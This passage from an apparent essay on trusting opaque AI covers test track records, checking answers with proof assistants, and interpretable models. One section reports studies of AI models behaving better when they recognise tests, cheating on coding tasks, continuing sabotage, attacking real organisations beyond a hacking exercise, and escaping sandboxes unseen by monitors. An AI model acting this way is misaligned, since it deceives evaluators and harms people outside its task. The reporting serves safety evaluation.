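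An ordinary test would not have caught the mistake. The test patients came from the same hospitals, where asthmatics also went to intensive care, so a model that predicted a low risk for them would have been right. In an invented example, 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. The model predicts a 5% risk, the test results match, and the hospital sends the next asthmatic patient home, where the risk is 25%. Premise 3 fails here because the hospital, by acting on the prediction, removes the treatment that made it true.

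Premise 1 also needs revision. The model reliably predicted who would die under the usual care, but the hospital needed to know who would die without that care, so the model's reliability did not justify using it to decide admissions. Defenders can accept this and specify that a system must be reliable at the task for which people use it. They can add that the test was at fault, since a randomised trial that let the model decide admissions would have revealed the problem without anyone examining how the model worked.

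But such a trial would have detected the error through the deaths of asthmatic patients sent home. Doctors found it without harm to anyone, because they could read the rule and knew enough to see that it was absurd.

### How long a record has to be

Premise 2 is a claim about measurement, and the arithmetic is simple. Let *p* be the chance that a system fails on any one trial. The chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

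(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p* this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system has no failures in *n* trials, one can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Three hundred trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 1%. If Deep Patient had made no mistakes on its 76,214 test patients, the bound would have been about one in 25,000. A bound of one in a million requires about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is one failure.

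For rare disasters, these numbers quickly become impractical. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated them for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years.

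The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases that will come up in use. Ten thousand test questions made by changing the names in one template are closer to one trial than to ten thousand. An overall failure rate can also hide a higher rate within a group. If 30,000 trials without a failure include 300 patients with asthma, the overall failure rate is below one in 10,000, but the rate for the asthmatic patients is only known to be below one in 100. After retraining, earlier trials no longer count unless the makers can show that the change did not matter.

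Premise 2 therefore holds easily for a system that is allowed to fail once in a thousand cases, but hardly at all for one that must fail less than once in a hundred million. Engineers estimate very small risks from their knowledge of the mechanism. They can calculate whether a bridge design is safe from the strength of steel and the weight of lorries, without building three million bridges to test it. They cannot do this for an opaque model, so the case for an explanation is strongest where failures are rare and terrible.

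### Systems that can recognise a test

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, engine software can detect that it is being tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed these emissions, because the software would have turned on the full controls each time.

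Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but a language model can acquire a comparable ability, called *evaluation awareness*, through training. This is because it learns from text that includes descriptions of tests, and because many test scenarios look contrived. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, warns that a system capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could look harmless in tests and behave differently in use. The 3/*n* rule would then bound the failure rate only in tests the system could recognise, leaving the rate in use unknown.

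In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the form of Anthropic's strongest model reserved for vetted users. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend, in 96% of cases. The figure comes from one pre-release test and counts the runs in which the possibility came up. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that the institute also found Google's Gemini 4 Argon stating outright in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found the ability to recognise tests in several Chinese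 systems, with Kimi K2.6 scoring 60% on the laboratory's measure.

A model may consider that it is being tested and still do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how many results are misleading. To find out whether a model's awareness affects its behaviour, someone has to change what the model is told and see whether it behaves differently.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this with a programming task that offers a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence announcing that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on only about 10% of runs across a larger set of such traps, against about 30% for the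 next best model. On an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, however, it did cheat. peralice calls these results, the work of a couple of days, very tentative, but they fit a model that avoids recognisable traps more than it avoids cheating.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect statements of the evaluation's objective moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For instance, an agent that mistakes a blocked file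 for a test of its persistence might work around a restriction that it would respect in ordinary work.

A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, as they usually did at the time, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then repeated the exercise in simulated copies for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where,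 when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

Given these results, testers cannot correct the scores by marking them all down, because a model may behave better or worse in tests than in use, depending on the model and on what it infers the test is about.

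Developers and outside testers have drawn rather different conclusions. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges severe hidden misalignment unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models, but lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes. The appeal to earlier models is an inductive argument of the kind Duede describes, with the added difficulty that those models were different systems. Apollo Research was more cautious about Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage from the model's documentation quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model stated its awareness of being tested so often that Apollo did not think its tests could provide much evidence either way.

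cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic publishes how often awareness occurs but little about what it does. By a measure that relies on reading the model's internals, awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A reader of that figure cannot tell whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, and so cannot adjust the safety scores.

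### Realistic tests, monitoring and limits on use

One remedy is to make tests that a model cannot distinguish from real work. UK AISI did this by recording the traffic of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and rebuilding the software around it. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) reports that models did little better than chance at telling records of these tests from those of the institute's own everyday use of Claude Code. In one test, the model takes over a job that an earlier agent has begun to sabotage, and testers grade whether it corrects the sabotage, ignores it or continues it. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, so the test can distinguish between models. But UK AISI cautions that the test covers a limited number of scenarios. An implausible task also remains implausible in a realistic setting,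 and the most dangerous actions seldom come up in ordinary work. The July incident showed that making the stakes real does not solve the problem.

Observing a system after release avoids the problem of resemblance, because the system is tested in the conditions where it is used. It can also provide enough trials, since a system that handles a million requests a day completes three million trials in three days. The difficulty is noticing the failures. A bank finds out when an approved borrower defaults, but never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Observers of language models that act on their own often depend on a monitor, usually another model that reviews the actions. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's least protected simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model, 45% of the escape attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off such a monitor,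 compared with under 15% for earlier models. The figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. Still, a record that misses failures like these will understate how often the system fails.

London proposes limiting each system to the tasks for which people have tested it. A hospital could safely use the pneumonia model to forecast how many patients will die under its present practice, because the record covers this, but forbid using it to decide whom to send home. Such limits are harder to set for a language model, which people buy because it will attempt almost anything. A hospital could approve one for summarising discharge letters and count its errors. After a year, the hospital would have a good record of the model's performance on that task, but none of its answers to the questions about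 drug dosages that doctors might also ask it.

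## Checking the answer instead of the system

A hospital needs a system's track record when it cannot tell whether the next answer is right, but sometimes someone can check the answer itself. If an untested program reports that 89 and 97 are factors of 8,633, anyone can check by multiplying them. The check works even if the program has failed a thousand times before and nobody knows how it found the factors.

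The argument for accepting such answers is short:

1. A sound check passes only correct answers.
2. People have good grounds to think this check is sound, and these grounds do not depend on the system that produced the answer.
3. The answer passed.
4. So people can accept it, however the system produced it.

Unlike the argument from a record, checking the answer doesn't depend on the next case resembling earlier ones. But it is useful only if the check is much simpler than the system, since otherwise people would have to trust a second thing they don't understand.

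### A counterexample anyone can check

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the example, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026).

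The conjecture is about maps that use only polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near a point. Where it is not zero, different inputs near that point have different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two inputs share an output, and another polynomial map can undo the first.

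Terence Tao writes the counterexample out in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map takes three numbers to three others, the last of which is 2*z*₁ − 3*z*₁²*z*₂ − *z*₁³*z*₃. This is 0 for the input (0, 0, −1/4) and also for (1, −3/2, 13/2), where it equals 2 + 4½ − 6½. The other two formulas also agree at these points, so two inputs share an output and the map has no inverse. A brief calculation shows that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which completes the refutation.

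Finding the map was far harder. For a map of this size, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to be zero, while each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to succeed.

If Fable had searched and found nothing, people would have had no comparable way to check its report. The conjecture was still open in two dimensions in July, and if a model reported no counterexample there, people would have to trust its search.

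### How a proof checker works

Most mathematical results do not come down to a few sums. For these, mathematicians increasingly use *proof assistants* such as Lean, which require both the statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the proof. Suppose the task is to prove that if *a* > *b* and *b* > *c*, then *a* > *c*, and the proof cites a general theorem about "greater than". The kernel proceeds roughly as follows:

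1. It confirms that it has already accepted the cited theorem.
2. It substitutes *a*, *b* and *c* into that theorem.
3. It compares the theorem's conditions with the assumptions supplied.
4. It compares the result with the statement to be proved, and rejects the proof if they differ.

A long proof contains many such steps, which lead back to a few axioms. The kernel doesn't search for proofs, so it can be far smaller than the programs that do. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, thinks writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because if a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

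People still have to trust the kernel, the axioms and anything else the proof relies on. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how the company got Lean to mark a bogus proof of a few lines as correct. In one extreme case, Lean's logical definition of an operation on text gave an empty result, while the compiled code for the same operation returned the whole text. The proof used both results to derive that an empty text equals a non-empty one, which is a contradiction from which any statement follows.

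The proof had used an optional shortcut that adds an axiom to treat the output of compiled code as established, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a proof showed the extra one beside the three standard ones. Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days. Users can guard against similar faults by checking a proof's list of axioms and running the proof through kernels written by other people.

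### Whether the proof answers the question

A kernel can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but it cannot check whether the statement means what was intended. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems that translate ordinary mathematical reasoning into Lean. It includes deliberately false steps, such as "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). One translator, Kimina, made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and since anything follows from an impossible assumption, the false step became provable.

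All four specialised translators they tested often turned false steps into true statements in this way, and those that handled correct steps best did it most often. General-purpose models did it significantly less. In *LeanSide* (2026), a study of a system meant to find mistakes in students' proofs, experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones.

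The invariant subspace problem shows how people can check the statement as well as the proof. It concerns a *Hilbert space*, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space but, in this case, infinitely many dimensions. The question is whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved rule for moving the points of the space, must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, into itself. In December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that proves the answer is no.

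The counterexample is the limit of an infinite construction, so nobody can test it by putting in a few numbers. Experts have been wrong about this problem before. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recalls that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer in January 2013. Within days a gap turned up that they could not close, and they withdrew the paper. The counterexample has a Lean proof, which two outside checkers accepted, but Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the new paper.

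People had to make that comparison. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the auditing site Go Check Yourself ran the proof through three kernels and found that it used only the three standard axioms. The auditors then expanded every definition in the statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces, not merely the more general Banach spaces, for which mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s. When they deleted the condition that the subspace be closed, which makes the claim false, Lean rejected the proof. These checks required someone who understood the problem, but the statement is much shorter than the proof, which depends on 55,855 definitions and theorems.

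### Proofs about software

Proofs can also cover what a program does. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The companies started from existing tests in a Google project that feeds programs large numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. Claude had to prove that the compiled test programs would exit normally on *every* input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

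*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that nobody will read. Nobody has to, because the kernel of a proof assistant called Rocq checked them. Claude also found and patched bugs along the way.

The proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) are limited to 239 ways into the libraries, and they assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) notes that x86 chips are much more widely used, though harder to model. A proof that a program won't crash also doesn't show that it does its job; for example, a login function that accepts every password still exits normally each time.

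*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives a fair picture of what to expect from verified code. Its author had an AI agent attack a compression program that other agents had written and verified. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the software that Lean programs run on. It also found a way to crash the program through a file reader that nobody had verified.

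Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a language model may write the proof along with a specification and a description of the program that nobody reviews. A model rewarded for completing proofs also has an incentive to weaken the specification. Anthropic's project reduced both risks by working on compiled code and taking its specifications from existing tests, although people still have to trust the project's model of the chip and of Linux.

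### The dispute over the four-colour theorem

Long before language models existed, philosophers argued about proofs that nobody can read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. If some map needed five, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken showed that this map would have to contain at least one of more than 1,800 arrangements of regions, but that it could not contain any of them. Checking the arrangements took over a thousand hours of computer time.

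In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko objected that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. Mathematicians can survey a traditional proof, meaning they can read it through and check it, but nobody could survey the computer's part of this one. People accepted that part because experience had taught them that computers are reliable, so their knowledge of the theorem rested partly on experience. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing the concept of proof.

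He compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius. Simon proves many theorems in the ordinary way, then starts announcing results whose proofs are too long to write down. The other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof, but surveying does not make it one. A new way to check proofs therefore does not change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980) that experience had always played a part in mathematical proof, since anyone who does a long calculation on paper relies on their own record of getting sums right.

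The replies seem right about knowledge, and later work has strengthened them. In 2005 Georges Gonthier checked the theorem in the proof assistant now called Rocq, using about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). People no longer had to trust a program written for this one problem. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem extends the point to a much longer proof, about 13 million lines according to Anthropic (2026). Tymoczko was right that confidence in such proofs depends partly on experience with machines. But "Simon says" describes a model that only announces a theorem, not one that supplies a proof for several independent kernels to check.

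William Thurston suggested in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the four-colour controversy arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about it. The proof's long list of cases didn't help them understand.

The Jacobian counterexample left the same gap, though mathematicians soon narrowed it. Tao relates the map to multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic splits into such a pair in three ways, which is why three inputs can share an output. But he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain in *Jacobian Conjecture* which terms appear in the formulas, but they don't explain the coefficients. Mathematicians gained this partial understanding by studying the map, without needing Fable's weights.

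### Answers without a complete check

Suppose Deep Patient gives someone a high score for schizophrenia. Doctors can't confirm the score by calculation. They can wait a year to see whether the disease appears, but by then the prediction is of little use.

Even waiting may not show whether a parole forecast was right. If a model puts a prisoner's risk of reoffending at 60% and the board refuses release, nobody learns what the prisoner would have done. If the board grants release and the prisoner commits no crime, the forecast may still have been sound, since it implied a 40% chance of that outcome. Only the results for many prisoners can show whether such forecasts are accurate, so this check has the same problems as the argument from a record.

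When an AI agent does a long task, part of the result is often easy to check, which can give false confidence in the rest. A company that asks an agent to move its customer database can count the records after the move, but the count won't show whether the agent also left a copy on an unprotected server. In the hacking exercise of July 2026, testers could confirm whether Claude Mythos 5 had retrieved the right piece of data, but they could not have learned from that alone that it had attacked real organisations.

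When an answer can be checked completely, requiring an explanation of how a model reached it gives no further reason to believe it. A journal would be no more certain of the Jacobian counterexample if it required someone to trace how Fable's weights produced it before accepting it. The journal could reasonably ask for an explanation of the mathematics, but that is a different requirement.

Checking the answer instead of the system makes it more important to require that people understand what the check establishes. Someone has to read the formal statement, its assumptions and the list of components that the proof assumes to be correct. A hospital buying verified software could demand these in a form its engineers can follow, without asking how the AI found the proof.

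Checking the answer does not weaken the case for an interpretability requirement for diagnoses, parole forecasts, loan decisions or most work by agents. The bank could prove that its loan model never reads the place-of-birth field, and a proof checker could confirm the proof. But the model might still infer birthplace from an applicant's name or address. To rule that out by proof, someone would first have to define unfair influence precisely enough for a machine to check.

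## Requiring models that people can read

An examiner can check much more easily whether a loan model uses an applicant's birthplace if the model is a short list of rules. Such a list is an *interpretable model*, one simple enough that a person can follow its whole computation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for requiring such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018).

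Rudin doubts that one definition of interpretability can serve every field. For tables of facts about people, a useful measure is how few facts the model uses, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Other definitions restrict the model's form, for example by requiring that a higher income never raise an applicant's estimated risk.

### A whole model in four lines

One of Rudin's examples predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years:

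1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The model contains nothing else, so anyone can apply it without a computer and find fault with it. For example, a defence lawyer could ask a court to explain why it predicts an arrest for a woman with three prior offences if she is 21 to 23, but not if she is 20, or 24 or older.

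The list looks like something a person wrote, but a program called CORELS produced it from data. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of people misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules)

If *λ* is 0.005, CORELS includes a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least half a percentage point. CORELS also proves that no other list built from the same conditions scores lower.

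Many American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS for the same purpose. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared the two methods on 6,907 Broward County defendants, repeatedly building lists from nine tenths of the data and testing them on the rest. Lists almost identical to the one above were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. The results varied by about two points from one test to the next, so the half-point gap doesn't show that either method is more accurate. Neither is impressive, since predicting that no one would be charged again would have been right 54% of the time.

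COMPAS is an awkward example for an argument about opaque trained models. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could understand the model if the company published it. In Burrell's terms, it is opaque because it is secret, not because it is complex. The same test provides more relevant evidence, because it also included random forests, which combine many decision trees, and several other trained models. None did significantly better than the short list.

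A short list also reduces the chance of a clerical error. If people enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three answers.

### Rudin's argument

The argument for using interpretable models has three premises:

1. If a post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes afterwards, always agreed with the black box, people could use the explanation and discard the black box.
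2. If the explanation sometimes disagrees, people cannot rely on it.
3. In many high-stakes tasks, an interpretable model is as accurate as a black box.
4. So people should not use black boxes for those tasks.

Premise 1 holds for an explanation that imitates the whole model, but not for one that covers a single decision. The statement "A slightly higher income would have reversed this refusal" can be exactly true even though a bank could not use it in place of the model to decide other applications. Rudin objects that such statements may not help, because one applicant might find it easier to save money and another to get a better-paid job, but the statements can still be true.

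Premise 2 is too strong as it stands. Rudin's example is an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, and people rely on many instruments with a known error rate of 10%. But a prisoner who receives one explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the 10% that are wrong. An explanation could also match a model's scores closely and still give a defendant the wrong reason. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since race is correlated with age and criminal record.

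Premise 3 therefore matters most. If a readable model is just as accurate as a black box, a court gains little from using the black box, however good the explanations are. If the readable model is less accurate, premises 1 and 2 show only that the black box has a drawback, which someone must weigh against the readable model's extra errors.

Rudin adds that people can make a model more accurate by reading it. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, which exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Doctors caught the asthma error in the pneumonia project in a similar way.

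### Why a simple model might do as well

Rudin's reason for expecting premise 3 to hold widely is the *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It contains every model *f* whose error is close to that of the best model, *f*\*:

error(*f*) ≤ error(*f*\*) + *ε*

If the best model is wrong 34% of the time and *ε* is one percentage point, every model that is wrong no more than 35% of the time belongs to the set. When data are limited and outcomes depend partly on chance, many quite different models fit the data about equally well, so the set is large. A larger and more varied set is more likely to include a simple model.

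*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes an early example from credit scoring. Bruce Hoadley of the company Fair Isaac found that models using 27 to 36 characteristics all performed equally well on test data. The readable models outperformed the black boxes, possibly because they were easier to troubleshoot.

A large Rashomon set makes a simple, accurate model likely but does not guarantee one. The argument is also weaker where the input almost determines the answer, as in identifying a bird from a clear photograph. The best model then makes very few errors, and a crude model will not come close to its accuracy. Premise 3 is safest in tasks like predicting arrests, where even the best models do poorly.

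Accuracy is also not enough to choose a model from the set, because two models that are each right 66% of the time may be wrong about different people. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes searching the set systematically for readable models that do well on fairness and privacy.

### What recent comparisons found

Much of the evidence for premise 3 concerns *additive models*, which give each fact its own score and add up the scores:

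score = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₘ(*x*ₘ)

Here *x*₁ might be income and *f*₁ a curve showing how risk changes with income. A person can inspect the model one curve at a time. In 2018 a credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A team that included Rudin entered an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the black boxes.

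The black boxes have improved since then. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. The best was TabPFN-3, a neural network already trained on huge numbers of artificial tables. It takes in a bank's past loans and new applications and needs no further training. It averaged 0.764 on the scale used for Deep Patient. The best conventional method, CatBoost, which adds up many decision trees, averaged 0.750.

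Logistic regression, which lenders have long used, did worse. In a further test on six of the datasets, with 15% of borrowers defaulting, it scored 0.716 and TabPFN-3 scored 0.783. These scores mean that, given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, TabPFN-3 would rate the defaulter as the higher risk about 78% of the time and logistic regression about 72%. That difference would matter to a bank and to the applicants it wrongly refused.

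This counts against premise 3 for lending, though not decisively. Baesens and colleagues did not test an additive model, the strongest readable competitor. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the overall default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. A bank can correct such a bias in a separate step, but the result shows that the ranking of models depends on the measure.

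*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its model already outperforms TabPFN-3 by a wide margin, so a readable model that matches this year's black box may not match next year's. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some interpretable structure in this family of models but says that people still understand very little about how the models compute predictions.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds additive models competitive with neural networks on data in tables, particularly small ones, but less accurate where the outcome depends on many facts in combination. Bicycle hire is a mild case, because the hour matters differently on a Monday and a Sunday. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines, which are additive models that can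 also include scores for pairs of facts, were among the best at predicting quantities.

### Models that are readable only in name

Adding pairs of inputs to an additive model improves accuracy but makes the model harder to read. Koike (2026) complains in *BAM* that the charts for such pairs are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative limits each chart to a single smooth hill or valley. On bicycle-hire data, the typical error was about 142 bicycles for a linear model, 100 for an additive model without pairs, 66 for Koike's model and 49 for an explainable boosting machine with pairs, whose charts Koike considers too complicated to read.

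People can also misjudge a simple model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its outputs, but worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted participants.

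Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) raises a more basic doubt. It argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, which makes it a poor tool for solving the problems that led people to ask for it. If the worry is discrimination, for instance, a regulator could test for it directly, as with the paired loan applications.

Koike's charts support Krishnan, since the same model counts as readable by one standard and unreadable by another. The notion is still useful, though, because some cases are clear. The four-line list is readable by any standard, and reading it establishes that only age, sex and prior offences can affect the forecast, which testing an opaque model cannot do. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote offers a way to make the notion more definite, by treating opacity in medicine as a problem only where it threatens particular purposes.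 The two Grote names are making sure that a model works beyond the setting in which it was developed and helping clinicians and machines decide well together.

### Images and language

Rudin's favourite example of a readable image model is a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, makes the same claim for the hardest image benchmarks. But a person can follow only the last step, because ordinary opaque layers still determine which heads count as similar. The network therefore does not meet the definition at the start of this section.

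The most thorough attempt for language is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI paper that produced the quotation-mark procedure. The researchers kept only the largest weights after each training step, about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. On 20 simple tasks in Python code, they compared these models with ordinary ones that predicted text equally well. The part of the network needed for a task was about 16 times smaller in the sparse models.

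Gao and colleagues predicted a model's failure by reading one of these circuits. The model determined whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Very long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models, but this does not make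 the models more capable.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate between the two. When they changed the type of quotation mark represented in the sparse model and used the links to transfer the change, the ordinary model's output changed to match. Readable models could therefore be useful without being powerful. But the sparse model is then an explanation of a black box, and premise 2 applies to it wherever the two models disagree.

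### A law that prefers readable models

Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who makes a similar proposal and thinks the obstacle is commercial, since nobody will pay for a few conditions that people can apply in their heads. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

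Where performance is equal, the case for the rule is strong. A defendant loses no accuracy and gains a forecast that a lawyer can check, while the burden falls mainly on companies that sell secret scores. But equal performance is hard to establish. If the rule applies only when performance is exactly equal, a black box that performs better by a thousandth will be exempt. Allowing a margin means someone has to decide how many extra mistakes readability is worth, and a court and a cancer clinic might reasonably give different answers.

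A company also has little reason to look hard for an interpretable model that would displace its product. Finding one can be difficult even for people who want to, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Rudin's weaker proposal would require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, without anyone having to prove that the two kinds of model are equally accurate. It still depends on companies making an honest effort to build accurate interpretable models, and Rudin observes that researchers often put less effort into tuning the methods they hope to beat. Regulators could reduce this problem by letting outsiders build competing models on the same data, where privacy permits.

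For loans, it seems better to start with the reporting duty, because the newest black boxes may have a real advantage there. For forecasts of re-arrest, the evidence supports the stronger rule, at least until someone shows that a black box does better.

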